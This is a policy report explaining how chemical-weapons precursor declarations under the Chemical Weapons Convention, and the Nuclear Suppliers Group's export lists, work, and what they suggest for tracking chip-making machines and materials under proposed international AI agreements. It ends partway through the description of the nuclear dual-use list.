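# Chemical and Nuclear Precursor Declarations as Models for Tracking Chip Inputs

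## What is a precursor declaration, and why would anyone want one for chip inputs?

In arms control, a precursor is a chemical from which someone could make a weapon agent. A precursor declaration is a government's report of how much of such a chemical its industry made, used, imported and exported. Nearly every state in the world has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which makes these reports a yearly duty. Governments that export nuclear technology run a related system through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common rules on which goods they may sell and on what conditions. Both systems start from the fact that a forbidden weapons programme has to buy things, often from ordinary companies. Some researchers who design international agreements on artificial intelligence now cite these systems as precedents for controlling the supply of AI chips.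 (Chipmakers use the word "precursor" too, for the gases and liquids from which they deposit thin films on silicon. Those are a different thing, and "deposition chemicals" is a safer name for them.)

### The undeclared fab

Proposals to limit AI usually work through chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) explains that chips are physical objects, so states can place verifiable controls on them more easily than on data or algorithms. One detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that favours halting the race to superintelligence. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require every cluster with more computing power than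 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be housed in a declared, monitored building. Inspectors could count the chips there and follow new ones from the known chip factories, or "fabs", to their declared buildings.

An undeclared fab is a chip factory, or part of one, that a state hides from the body verifying the agreement, so its chips are never counted. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, verifiers need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If there is even one undeclared fab, a single search is not enough, because the hidden stock keeps growing afterward. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, but they expect this to change as violations come to require less computing power.

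Inspecting a known fab is easier than finding an undeclared one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of fabs and data centres as deployable now, with labour as the main constraint. But inspectors need to know where to go. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats checking what a state has declared and ruling out anything undeclared as separate tasks. Satellites and informants can help with the second task. Invoices might help too, because whoever runs an undeclared fab still has to equip it and keep it supplied.

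### What a fab buys

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The machines add and remove material on a thin disk of silicon, called a wafer, until it carries complex patterns of wires and circuits. A new chip factory, or fab, costs $10–20 billion, and the machines account for 70 to 80 per cent of that. Many sell for $5–10 million each. The most expensive, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns, cost up to nearly $400 million each, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of them.

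A fab's operators buy most of their machines once, but they have to reorder consumables for as long as the fab runs. Isaacs (2025), in testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, listed the main materials for the wafer-processing stage: polysilicon, wafers, photomasks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern), photoresists (light-sensitive coatings), wet chemicals, gases, and slurries for polishing the wafer flat. "Chip input" is a convenient name for both the machines and the consumables, from an EUV machine to a tank of gas.

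These goods differ in how much a purchase reveals about the buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* separates basic materials, such as metals, chemicals and gases, from specially processed inputs, such as photoresists and photomasks. Many industries buy nitrogen or sulphuric acid, so even a large order is very weak evidence that the buyer makes chips. An order for photoresist is stronger evidence, because its buyers are largely companies that make chips, displays and printed circuit boards.

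Even a revealing purchase shows only that somebody is making chips, not which kind, because some of the processes behind AI chips also produce smartphone chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The useful clue would more likely be the customer or the delivery address, for example if wafers were regularly shipped to a town where the state has declared no fab.

### The chemical treaty and the nuclear suppliers

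The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but it could not sensibly ban most of the chemicals used to make them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes, but a single reaction can turn it into mustard gas. Arms-control specialists call such a good a dual-use item, and they use "diversion" to mean moving it from its stated lawful use to a forbidden one. The convention sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, with different duties for each. Member governments collect figures from their companies and declare them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit declared plants to check the figures. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site.

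The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of some fifty governments that agree on lists of nuclear and nuclear-related goods and on conditions for exporting them. It has no inspectors or treaty of its own, and each government applies the lists and conditions through its own licensing office. For the most sensitive goods, those on the group's "trigger list", the main condition is that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards in the receiving country, meaning that it keeps accounts of nuclear material there and inspects the facilities. For many other goods, the licensing office relies on an end-use declaration, in which the buyer or its government states who will use the good, where and for what.

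This difference matters a good deal for chip inputs. In the chemical system, both the importing and exporting states report, so officials in The Hague can compare their figures. The nuclear group operates through suppliers, which has the advantage that a few supplier countries can start such a group without the consent of the state that worries them. But membership gives them no right to visit the buyer's factory.

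### Baker's proposal: watch the suppliers

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how verifiers might use purchases to find secret chip production. A state might hide production by under-reporting a declared fab's output, installing extra machines there without reporting them, or building an entire fab in secret.

For declared fabs, Baker suggested monitoring what they procure and looking for undeclared purchases of materials or machines, much as a tax inspector might compare a restaurant's flour bill with the number of pizzas on its books. Instruments on the machines and monitors at the gates would provide further checks. These methods don't work for a fab whose location is unknown, so Baker also suggested monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs, again looking for undeclared purchases. Verifiers would look for signs of construction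 with satellites and other national intelligence technology, and use challenge inspections to settle suspicions about particular places. Where one or two companies dominate the supply of a product, Baker would consider cameras and perimeter monitoring at the supplier's site.

Baker offered this as a hypothetical design rather than a recommendation, to show that methods from nuclear arms control *could* be used to keep reliable accounts of AI chips.

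Baker argues that even false declarations are useful. A state willing to hide a fab will also be willing to lie on a form, but having to report forces it into "much more detailed lies", which are easier to disprove. If Russia reported only its national total of intercontinental missiles, the United States would need to know about many of Russia's bases to prove the figure false. If Russia had to report the number at each base, a visit to one base might be enough. The same should hold for a state that reports its photoresist use fab by fab instead of as a single national figure.

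A false declaration can also contradict other records. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite. Syria later told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents said it was for acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, where the IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. This is a good example of an independent record contradicting an end-use statement. It is a weaker example of detection, because the barite documents only strengthened an existing case. Israel had already bombed the building, and Western intelligence agencies had told the IAEA about it.

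Baker's nuclear precedents for watching purchases have the same limitation. Intelligence agencies did most of the monitoring, through human sources, intercepted shipments and shared intelligence. The example of a compulsory system is the 2015 nuclear deal, which required Iran to notify a commission and get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. For chips, Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large secret stock, and judges that some of them could catch at least nine attempts in ten. That rating applies to a combination of instruments on the machines, the various methods for finding undeclared machines, inspections for diverted chips, and a compulsory waiting period before anyone destroys old chips. Baker gives no such rating to sales monitoring on its own.

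### The draft treaty and the proposals of 2026

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a new technical body to coordinate monitoring of AI chip factories and "key inputs to chip production", to prevent anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. Monitoring would cover the making of processors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory stacked beside the processor in an AI chip), then testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop where monitoring proved impossible.

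The article restricts chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Member states could normally sell AI chips to one another, but a sale of chip-making equipment between members would need the consensus of the agreement's executive council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, while a fab can produce them for many years. They particularly worry about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws.

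The definition of a key input is less clear. The draft leaves most definitions to a still unwritten annex, and the commentary gives EUV machines as its example. Article VI does not explicitly require anyone to declare purchases of wafers, gases or photoresists. Scher and colleagues cite the chemical convention's listed precursors and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but as precedents for embargoes on sales. They do not discuss whether declarations under either system ever led anyone to a hidden plant.

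In a shorter paper from the same institute, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) would restrict materials such as silicon wafers as well as machines. They rate the technological readiness of such restrictions as medium, meaning that putting them into practice would take significant effort. They rate the readiness of monitoring for new fab construction as high.

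The proposals of 2026 mostly cover chips and the machines that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight earlier plans for international agreements. Six track chip production, three provide for inspections of fabs, and two include export controls on fab equipment. The comparison has no category for reports on purchases of materials. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves suggest tracking chip-making equipment alongside chips once smaller fabs become a threat. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that new production is trackable because suppliers are concentrated, and warns that tracking would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries whose participation matters most.

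EUV machines are an attractive place to start because only one company makes them and their price rules out casual buyers, but declarations would need to cover other machines too. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers, shut out of the EUV market, are acquiring and repurposing an older type of printing machine that uses deep-ultraviolet light. Even a complete register of EUV machines would tell a verifier nothing about a fab that relies on these older machines.

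### Three kinds of success

A system for tracking chip inputs could succeed by *denying supply*, so that someone trying to build a secret fab cannot get a machine or material, or gets it late and at great expense. This can work even if nobody knows where the fab is. Evidence of success would include refused licences, abandoned projects and long delays.

It could also succeed by *detecting diversion*, in which the sale was lawful and the paperwork named a legitimate user, but the goods went somewhere else. If a declared fab receives 10,000 wafers and passes 2,000 to a secret site, the verifier succeeds by noticing that 2,000 are missing.

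The remaining kind of success is *revealing an undeclared facility*, where a record of sales or purchases leads the verifier to a plant that the state has not declared. This kind matters most for the undeclared-fab problem, and it needs a strict test. A record that helps confirm what a spy has already reported deserves some credit, but less than one that starts the search.

Nuclear history shows why these should be judged separately. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But the same safeguards, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker counted four states in which the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea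 and Iran. In Iraq, the IAEA was using exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War.

The aims can also work against each other. If foreign suppliers refuse to sell to a state, it has a strong reason to develop its own, and Scher and colleagues note that China already has an emerging domestic supply chain for AI chips. Once the wafer maker, the gas company and the fab all answer to the government doing the hiding, no foreign exporter has a record of the sale.

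## How do the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and declarations work?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is much broader than the declarations that governments send to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which cover particular chemicals in particular quantities.

### What the convention bans

Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for permitted purposes and held in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, a waterworks may keep a cylinder of chlorine but an army may not keep one to release over a town, even though chlorine is not on any of the convention's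 schedules. The rule also covers toxic chemicals that have not yet been invented.

Inspectors can often measure how much of a chemical a laboratory holds, and the quantity can be evidence of intentions they cannot observe directly. If a laboratory needs a few grams of a toxic chemical for its experiments but stores a tonne, the excess is evidence that it has another purpose in mind.

The convention's three schedules identify the chemicals that governments must report and inspectors check. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states explicitly that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. An AI agreement could similarly ban every undeclared fab, whatever it buys, while keeping the list of reportable chip inputs short.

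### The three schedules

Governments decide which schedule a chemical belongs in by weighing how dangerous it is, how close it is to a finished agent, and how much of it lawful industry needs. They don't use a formula to combine these criteria.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use. It contains agents that states have developed or used as weapons, some close chemical relatives of those agents, and precursors only one production stage away from them. Some Schedule 1 chemicals do have peaceful uses. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* gives the example of saxitoxin, a poison that laboratories use to calibrate tests for contaminated shellfish. Biomedical researchers have used ricin, also in Schedule 1, as a tool.

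Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry uses but does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists a few toxic chemicals, such as the neurotoxic compound BZ, which is also an intermediate in making some medicines. Part B lists precursors, many of them close to the final stage of making an agent. These include thiodiglycol, the mustard-gas precursor, and dimethyl methylphosphonate, which is related to certain nerve-agent precursors. Manufacturers add dimethyl methylphosphonate to textiles and foamed plastics as a flame retardant.

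Schedule 3 is for dangerous chemicals that industry may produce on a large scale. For example, armies have used phosgene as a weapon, and manufacturers use it to make plastics. Triethanolamine, an ingredient of shampoo, is also a precursor of the blistering agent nitrogen mustard.

Each of the 17 entries in Schedule 3 covers a single chemical, but several entries in Schedules 1 and 2 cover whole families. One entry in Schedule 2, for example, covers almost any chemical with a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atoms. This stops a buyer from escaping the rules by ordering a slightly different molecule. It also means that the schedules cover many more chemicals than they have entries. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the convention, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook includes 2,236 scheduled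 chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023.

### Two thresholds

The convention sets two yearly quantity thresholds for most classes of chemical. A government must report any site above the declaration threshold, and the OPCW can routinely inspect any site above the inspection threshold, which is usually higher. The table combines the treaty's figures with those in OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), which the organisation last revised in 2022.

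| Class | Activity that counts | Declaration threshold, per year | Inspection threshold, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production at government-approved facilities | No general minimum; laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine are exempt | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2A, starred (BZ) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, others | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
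| Schedule 2B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production only | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, site total | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| One unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production by synthesis in one plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

NACWC's *Thresholds* gives the rule of thumb that inspection starts at ten times the declaration level. The multiple is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but a little under seven for Schedule 3.

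The convention treats Schedule 1 chemicals differently, limiting the chemicals themselves as well as requiring reports. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for all permitted purposes. It must do most of its production at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. It must declare a new facility at least 180 days before operations begin. For nearly all transfers between members, both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days in advance.

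The activities each schedule covers matter as much as the quantities. "Production" means forming a chemical by a reaction, "consumption" means turning it into another chemical, and "processing" means a physical step such as mixing or purifying. For Schedule 3, only producers declare their sites, so a shampoo factory could use 1,000 tonnes of triethanolamine a year without appearing in any site declaration. An undeclared fab would use chip inputs rather than produce them, so the Schedule 2 rule, which also covers users, is the more relevant precedent.

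Even the Schedule 2 rule does not cover everyone who handles the chemical. A site that only imports or exports it does not need a site declaration, and repackaging does not count as processing. Governments can also ignore mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical, while the general cut-off for Schedule 2A is 1 per cent.

### Plants declared for what they could make

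The last two rows of the table cover "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are on none of the schedules. The definition covers most identifiable carbon compounds but not polymers, and sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. Guidance from the UK government (2016) explains that these plants matter because of their versatile production capabilities. A pesticide factory with the right reactors and pipework might later be used to make chemical weapons. The declaration threshold is lower for plants that work with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in nerve agents and mustard gas.

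The government's declaration for such a site gives its name, owner, address, main activities, approximate number of plants and production in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. It does not have to name each chemical. These sites are the largest class, accounting for 4,617 of the 5,502 declarable industrial facilities at the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

Any member can ask the OPCW for the list of declared sites and compare it with satellite pictures or its own intelligence. If it finds a large organic-chemicals plant missing from the list, the omission is itself a breach, and nobody has to prove that the plant made a weapon. Like a chemical plant, a fab can change its products, so a duty to declare every fab above a certain capacity would give verifiers the same advantage.

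### From the plant to The Hague

Declarations start with information from companies. In Britain, the national authority sends the site operator a legal notice, and the operator fills in an electronic form. It is an offence to miss the deadline without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) requires the operator to identify each plant and its production capacity, and to report how much of the chemical the site produced, processed, consumed, bought, sold, imported and exported. The operator must also state the purpose and break down imports and exports by country.

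Two further parts of the British form cover the site's suppliers within the country and its customers, so British officials can follow a chemical from one company to the next. But the convention does not oblige them to give the OPCW the names of domestic customers. They need to report only a category for these customers, such as "other industry" or "trader", and the type of final product if possible. If a government diverted a shipment, the most useful information for tracing it might therefore stay with that government.

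Each year, the national authority sends the OPCW a declaration of past activities within 90 days after the year ends, and a declaration of anticipated activities at least 60 days before the next year begins. If a plant later adds an activity, the government must declare the addition at least five days before the activity starts. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the forecast includes the expected periods of production or use, preferably to within three months, which helps inspectors arrive when the plant is running. For Schedule 3 chemicals, governments report production in ranges, starting at 30 to 200 tonnes.

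Governments also submit aggregate national data, the country's yearly totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. Schedule 2 totals cover production, processing, consumption, imports and exports, while Schedule 3 totals cover only production, imports and exports. Imports and exports are broken down by partner country, but not by shipment or company. The declaration thresholds also apply to the national totals, so very small trades don't appear in the data. If the total is above the threshold but trade with one partner is below it, the government can write "less than 30 tonnes" for that partner instead of an exact figure.

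These totals do not fully account for the chemicals. For Schedule 2, an analyst could add production to imports and subtract exports and consumption, but would not know how much of the remainder was in storage, because the convention does not require figures for stocks. For Schedule 3, the analyst would not know consumption either. Only the small Schedule 1 facilities have to report what they held at the end of the year.

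Trade data allow a different check because two governments report the same transfer. Suppose one state reports exporting 46 tonnes of thiodiglycol to another, which reports importing 40. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, compare the figures and find a 6-tonne gap. A gap larger than the declaration threshold, here 1 tonne, is called a transfer discrepancy. The Secretariat writes to both governments and encourages them to review their data and resolve the discrepancy together.

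OPCW's handbook lists mostly mundane explanations for these discrepancies: a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, customs officers do not know the rules, or a clerk confuses the units. Some governments have also disagreed about what counts as an import. In 2008 the members adopted voluntary guidelines that define an import as the physical movement of a chemical into a country, excluding transit, and treat the country of dispatch as the origin. Discrepancies have nevertheless remained a problem.

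As with home-made wafers, this comparison cannot reveal a diversion of thiodiglycol that never crosses a border.

When a declaration is unclear, the Secretariat asks for clarification. Members have agreed to respond within 90 days. If a member does not, and the Secretariat cannot tell whether it can inspect a site without the missing information, it reports the matter to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing committee of member states.

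### How inspectors choose a site, and what they do there

The Secretariat selects Schedule 2 sites for inspection according to risk, considering the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities on site, the plant's capacity and how easily someone could convert it to make an agent. For Schedule 3 and the unlisted organic chemicals, it selects sites at random, with weights that account for geographical balance and what it knows about each site. Schedule 1 facilities are subject to systematic inspection and to monitoring with on-site instruments.

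The Convention allows no more than two routine inspections a year at any Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or other production site under the rules for its class. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together, each state also has an annual limit of three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 such sites can therefore receive up to 8 inspections a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites, and a state with 1,000 sites can receive no more than that, so the states with the largest chemical industries can have the smallest share of their sites inspected.

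For a Schedule 2 inspection, the state gets at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the site, and the visit can last up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours, and the notice is 120 hours, which gives a manager with something to hide five days to prepare.

At the plant, inspectors may look at where raw materials arrive, the feed lines, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste treatment. They check that the activities match the declaration and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. They can also take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. At a Schedule 2 site, they also check that the declared chemical has not gone to a forbidden use, and the site has to provide access to relevant records. At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors see the records only if the state agrees that this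 would help. This difference matters a lot for detecting diversion, because an inspector who cannot compare deliveries with output has to rely mostly on what is visible that day.

After an inspection, the inspectors report any uncertainties, issues that need further attention and information missing from the declaration. They usually find missing information, as they did in just over half of the industrial inspections in 2024. The government then sends a corrected page marked with the inspection's code so that the Secretariat can close the file.

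### A plant that uses thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol is still in part B of Schedule 2. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025) reproduces the Schedule 2 entries in an annex and gives thiodiglycol a declaration threshold of 1 tonne.

Suppose a factory buys 6 tonnes of pure thiodiglycol a year and mixes it into ink. Mixing counts as processing, so the 6 tonnes put the factory over the declaration threshold. The factory reports to its national authority, and the government tells the OPCW where the factory is, how much thiodiglycol it processed and what type of product it made. The government also includes the 6 tonnes in its national total. The factory's customers do not have to report the ink if it is no more than 30 per cent thiodiglycol.

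However, the inspection threshold is 10 tonnes, so the OPCW cannot routinely inspect the factory for its thiodiglycol. No international inspector checks that all 6 tonnes went into ink, although that is enough to make several tonnes of mustard gas. At the end of 2024, only 229 of the 457 declarable Schedule 2 sites were subject to inspection. Inspectors might still visit the factory for another reason, for example if it also synthesised more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, but they would then focus on those chemicals.

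Suppose the ink sells well and the factory needs 12 tonnes. If the government had forecast only 6, it must declare the increase at least five days before the factory crosses the inspection threshold. The OPCW can then select the site for a Schedule 2 inspection, and a newly declared site of this size should receive its first inspection within a year. Inspectors could arrive with 48 hours' notice, compare the thiodiglycol delivered with the ink produced, and take samples to check for mustard gas, a Schedule 1 chemical.

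The factory cannot avoid inspection just by cutting its use the following year, because the Schedule 2 thresholds take account of the previous three calendar years. If it processed 12 tonnes in 2026 and 6 tonnes a year after that, it would remain open to inspection until the end of 2029.

Whether the 12 tonnes can trigger a routine inspection depends on how they are split between sites. Under British guidance, a site's total includes all its plants, so two workshops behind the same fence using 6 tonnes each would count as one 12-tonne site. If two factories in different towns used 6 tonnes each, both would be below the inspection threshold, and the OPCW would have no right to a routine Schedule 2 inspection at either. The national total would still show 12 tonnes, and every declaration could be accurate. Anyone setting thresholds for chip inputs would have to decide whether to add up a company's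 purchases across all its sites.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. Inspectors can enter a suspected secret plant only if another member state requests a challenge inspection. The Secretariat cannot start one, even if its analysts notice something odd in the trade figures. In October 2025, the OPCW Director-General reminded member governments that the Secretariat has no power to initiate any investigation (OPCW, 2025).

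A state requesting a challenge inspection has to explain which part of the convention it thinks the other state may have broken, and give the information behind its concern. It also has to identify the site, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second (about 30 metres on the ground). States can therefore use challenge inspections to test a suspicion about a particular place, but not to search a country for a plant whose location is unknown.

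The process moves quickly by diplomatic standards. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. If it objects to the requesting state's boundary, it can propose another, but it must bring the inspectors to one of the two within 36 hours of landing. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on a boundary. The inspectors must get access inside the requested boundary within 108 hours of landing.

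The state can still restrict what inspectors see. Under a procedure called managed access, it negotiates how much access they get to particular places and may protect national-security information. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way.

By July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection or the convention's formal investigation of alleged use, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had asked for other kinds of mission, including operations in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Secretariat has kept training for challenge inspections, but some governments have not made basic arrangements for them. At the end of May 2025, 51 had yet to designate the airports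 or other points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had provided no record of the radio frequencies available to inspectors.

AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that an OPCW team searched undeclared sites in Syria in May 2026 and found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. But the old government had fallen in December 2024, and the new authorities supported the search.

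## How do the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists work?

Unlike the OPCW, the Nuclear Suppliers Group deals only with exports. Its 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China, maintain a trigger list of nuclear goods and a dual-use list of industrial goods that could also serve a weapons programme. The group's guidelines set out what a government should establish before it licenses the export of anything on either list.

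*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered for the group's chair in May, describes the guidelines as voluntary. They bind companies only because each participating government writes them into its own law.

### Where the lists came from

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars its members from supplying nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, but the treaty does not define that phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. According to the history of this "Zangger Committee" in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), its list became known as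 the trigger list because exporting anything on it "triggers" IAEA safeguards.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Seven suppliers began meeting in London the next year to agree on common rules that, unlike the Zangger Committee's, would also commit suppliers outside the treaty, including France. They published their guidelines in 1978, with a trigger list that drew on Zangger's, and the group was then inactive until 1991.

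Much of the present system dates from a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, after the discovery that Iraq had diverted imported dual-use goods to a secret weapons programme. At the meeting, which the group describes in its own account (IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic*, 2026), participants agreed to control dual-use goods and to notify one another when they refused to export them. They also agreed to supply trigger-list goods to a state without nuclear weapons only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In 2004 the group added a catch-all control for goods on neither list.

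### The trigger list

The trigger list, set out in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines Part 1*, covers nuclear material, reactors, and the plants and equipment for enriching uranium, making fuel, reprocessing used fuel and producing heavy water. Unlike the treaty's export rule, it also covers related technology, such as the design information for building a reactor.

Equipment belongs on the list if it was especially designed or prepared for handling or producing nuclear material. Because the test is what an item was made for, similar items can fall under different rules. In 2008, for example, the Zangger Committee added valves especially designed or prepared for gas-centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Certain other valves, which chemical plants and many other factories use, are on the dual-use list instead.

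The trigger list is also illustrative. It names types of equipment, and a long annex describes examples in detail, but the examples are not exhaustive. An item that no entry describes is still covered if it meets the "especially designed or prepared" test. This makes it harder to escape the rules with a small design change, much as the chemical schedules do by covering whole families of molecules. But licensing officers have to use judgement, and officers in two countries may reach different decisions about the same pump.

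For a few materials, even the buyer's purpose matters. In November 2025 the Zangger Committee clarified that its list controls heavy water and deuterium only when they are for use in a nuclear reactor. An officer therefore has to know how the buyer will use heavy water before deciding whether the list applies.

An EUV machine would pass an equivalent test easily. Nitrogen would not, because its producers do not make it especially for anyone.

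### The conditions for a trigger-list export

The main condition applies to the buyer's country, not the item. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) require a buyer state without nuclear weapons to have an agreement in force with the IAEA that puts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities. Diplomats call these full-scope safeguards. To import a component for one reactor, a state must accept inspectors at its other reactors too, including any it built without foreign help. The equivalent for chips would be to sell a state a lithography machine only if it let inspectors monitor all its fabs.

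This is probably the trigger list's most useful idea for anyone worried about undeclared fabs, because it uses a sale to obtain inspection rights that go far beyond the goods sold. But inspection rights alone do not reveal facilities a state does not declare.

The receiving government must also give formal assurances that the goods won't be used in any nuclear explosive, and must protect the material and facilities against theft. It must promise to conclude another safeguards agreement covering the supplied goods if its current one ends. If the IAEA decides it can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments should work out another way of checking. A recipient that rejects the alternative should return the goods if the supplier asks.

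If a buyer resells the goods, the new recipient must give the same assurances as the original buyer. For the most sensitive goods, including enrichment and reprocessing equipment, heavy water and material usable in weapons, the buyer also needs the original supplier's consent. This rule also covers plants and equipment of the same type that the buyer derives from its imports, so a state cannot lawfully copy an imported enrichment plant and sell the copy without that consent. A similar clause might be useful in rules for chip-making machines, since a state could take an imported machine apart and learn to build its own.

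Suppliers should be especially reluctant to export enrichment and reprocessing technology. The buyer must be a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply fully with it, and the supplier should seek a binding promise that an enrichment plant will not be used to enrich uranium above 20 per cent. The two lists connect here because suppliers should also show particular restraint if more than one participating government has an active refusal on file, under the dual-use rules, against organisations in the buyer's country.

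The full-scope condition does not apply to exports to the nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, which include China, Russia and the United States. An AI agreement that exempted the leading chipmaking powers in the same way would exempt the states it most needs to check. A supplier can also waive the condition if a delivery is essential to the safety of an existing reactor, or if the contract predates the rule. According to Reitmann, Russia used both of these grounds to supply India between the late 1990s and 2007, and China claimed in 2004 that an old agreement allowed it to supply reactors to Pakistan. Other participants objected that the documents contained no real commitment to supply anything, but they could not stop the sales. In 2008 the group exempted India's civilian nuclear trade from the condition by common agreement.

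### The dual-use list

According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines Part 2*, the dual-use list has six categories: industrial equipment, materials, equipment for separating uranium isotopes, equipment for heavy-water plants, test equipment for developing nuclear explosives, and components for the explosives themselves. The first version had about 65 items, by the count in VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The current industrial category includes machine tools, furnaces, presses, robots and vibration testers.

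The list is definitive, meaning an item is on it only if it fits the description in an entry. The group says it words the entries narrowly, to cover only goods that are "significant" and "controllable". A significant item would make a real difference to a weapons programme. The group's technical experts consider dropping items that have become so widely available that governments can no longer control them.

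Most entries use measurements to separate the worrying version of a product from the ordinary one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) gives the wording that participants adopted for three of them in July 2023:

- *Composite tubes.* The entry covers tubes with an inside diameter of 75 to 650 mm and a thickness of 12 mm or less, made from certain strong fibres or resin-coated carbon fibre. A centrifuge needs a light, strong tube of this kind for its rotor.
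- *Hydrogen distillation columns.* These separate heavy hydrogen from the ordinary kind at very low temperatures. The entry covers columns designed to work at 15 to 35 kelvin (about −258 to −238°C) and 0.1 to 1 megapascal. They must also be at least 30 cm across and have an effective length of at least 4 m, and be built of certain fine-grained stainless steels or an equivalent material.
- *Platinised catalysts.* The entry covers water-resistant catalysts specially designed or prepared to help recover tritium from heavy water, or to produce or upgrade heavy water. It contains no measurement at all and relies on the purpose, as the trigger list does.

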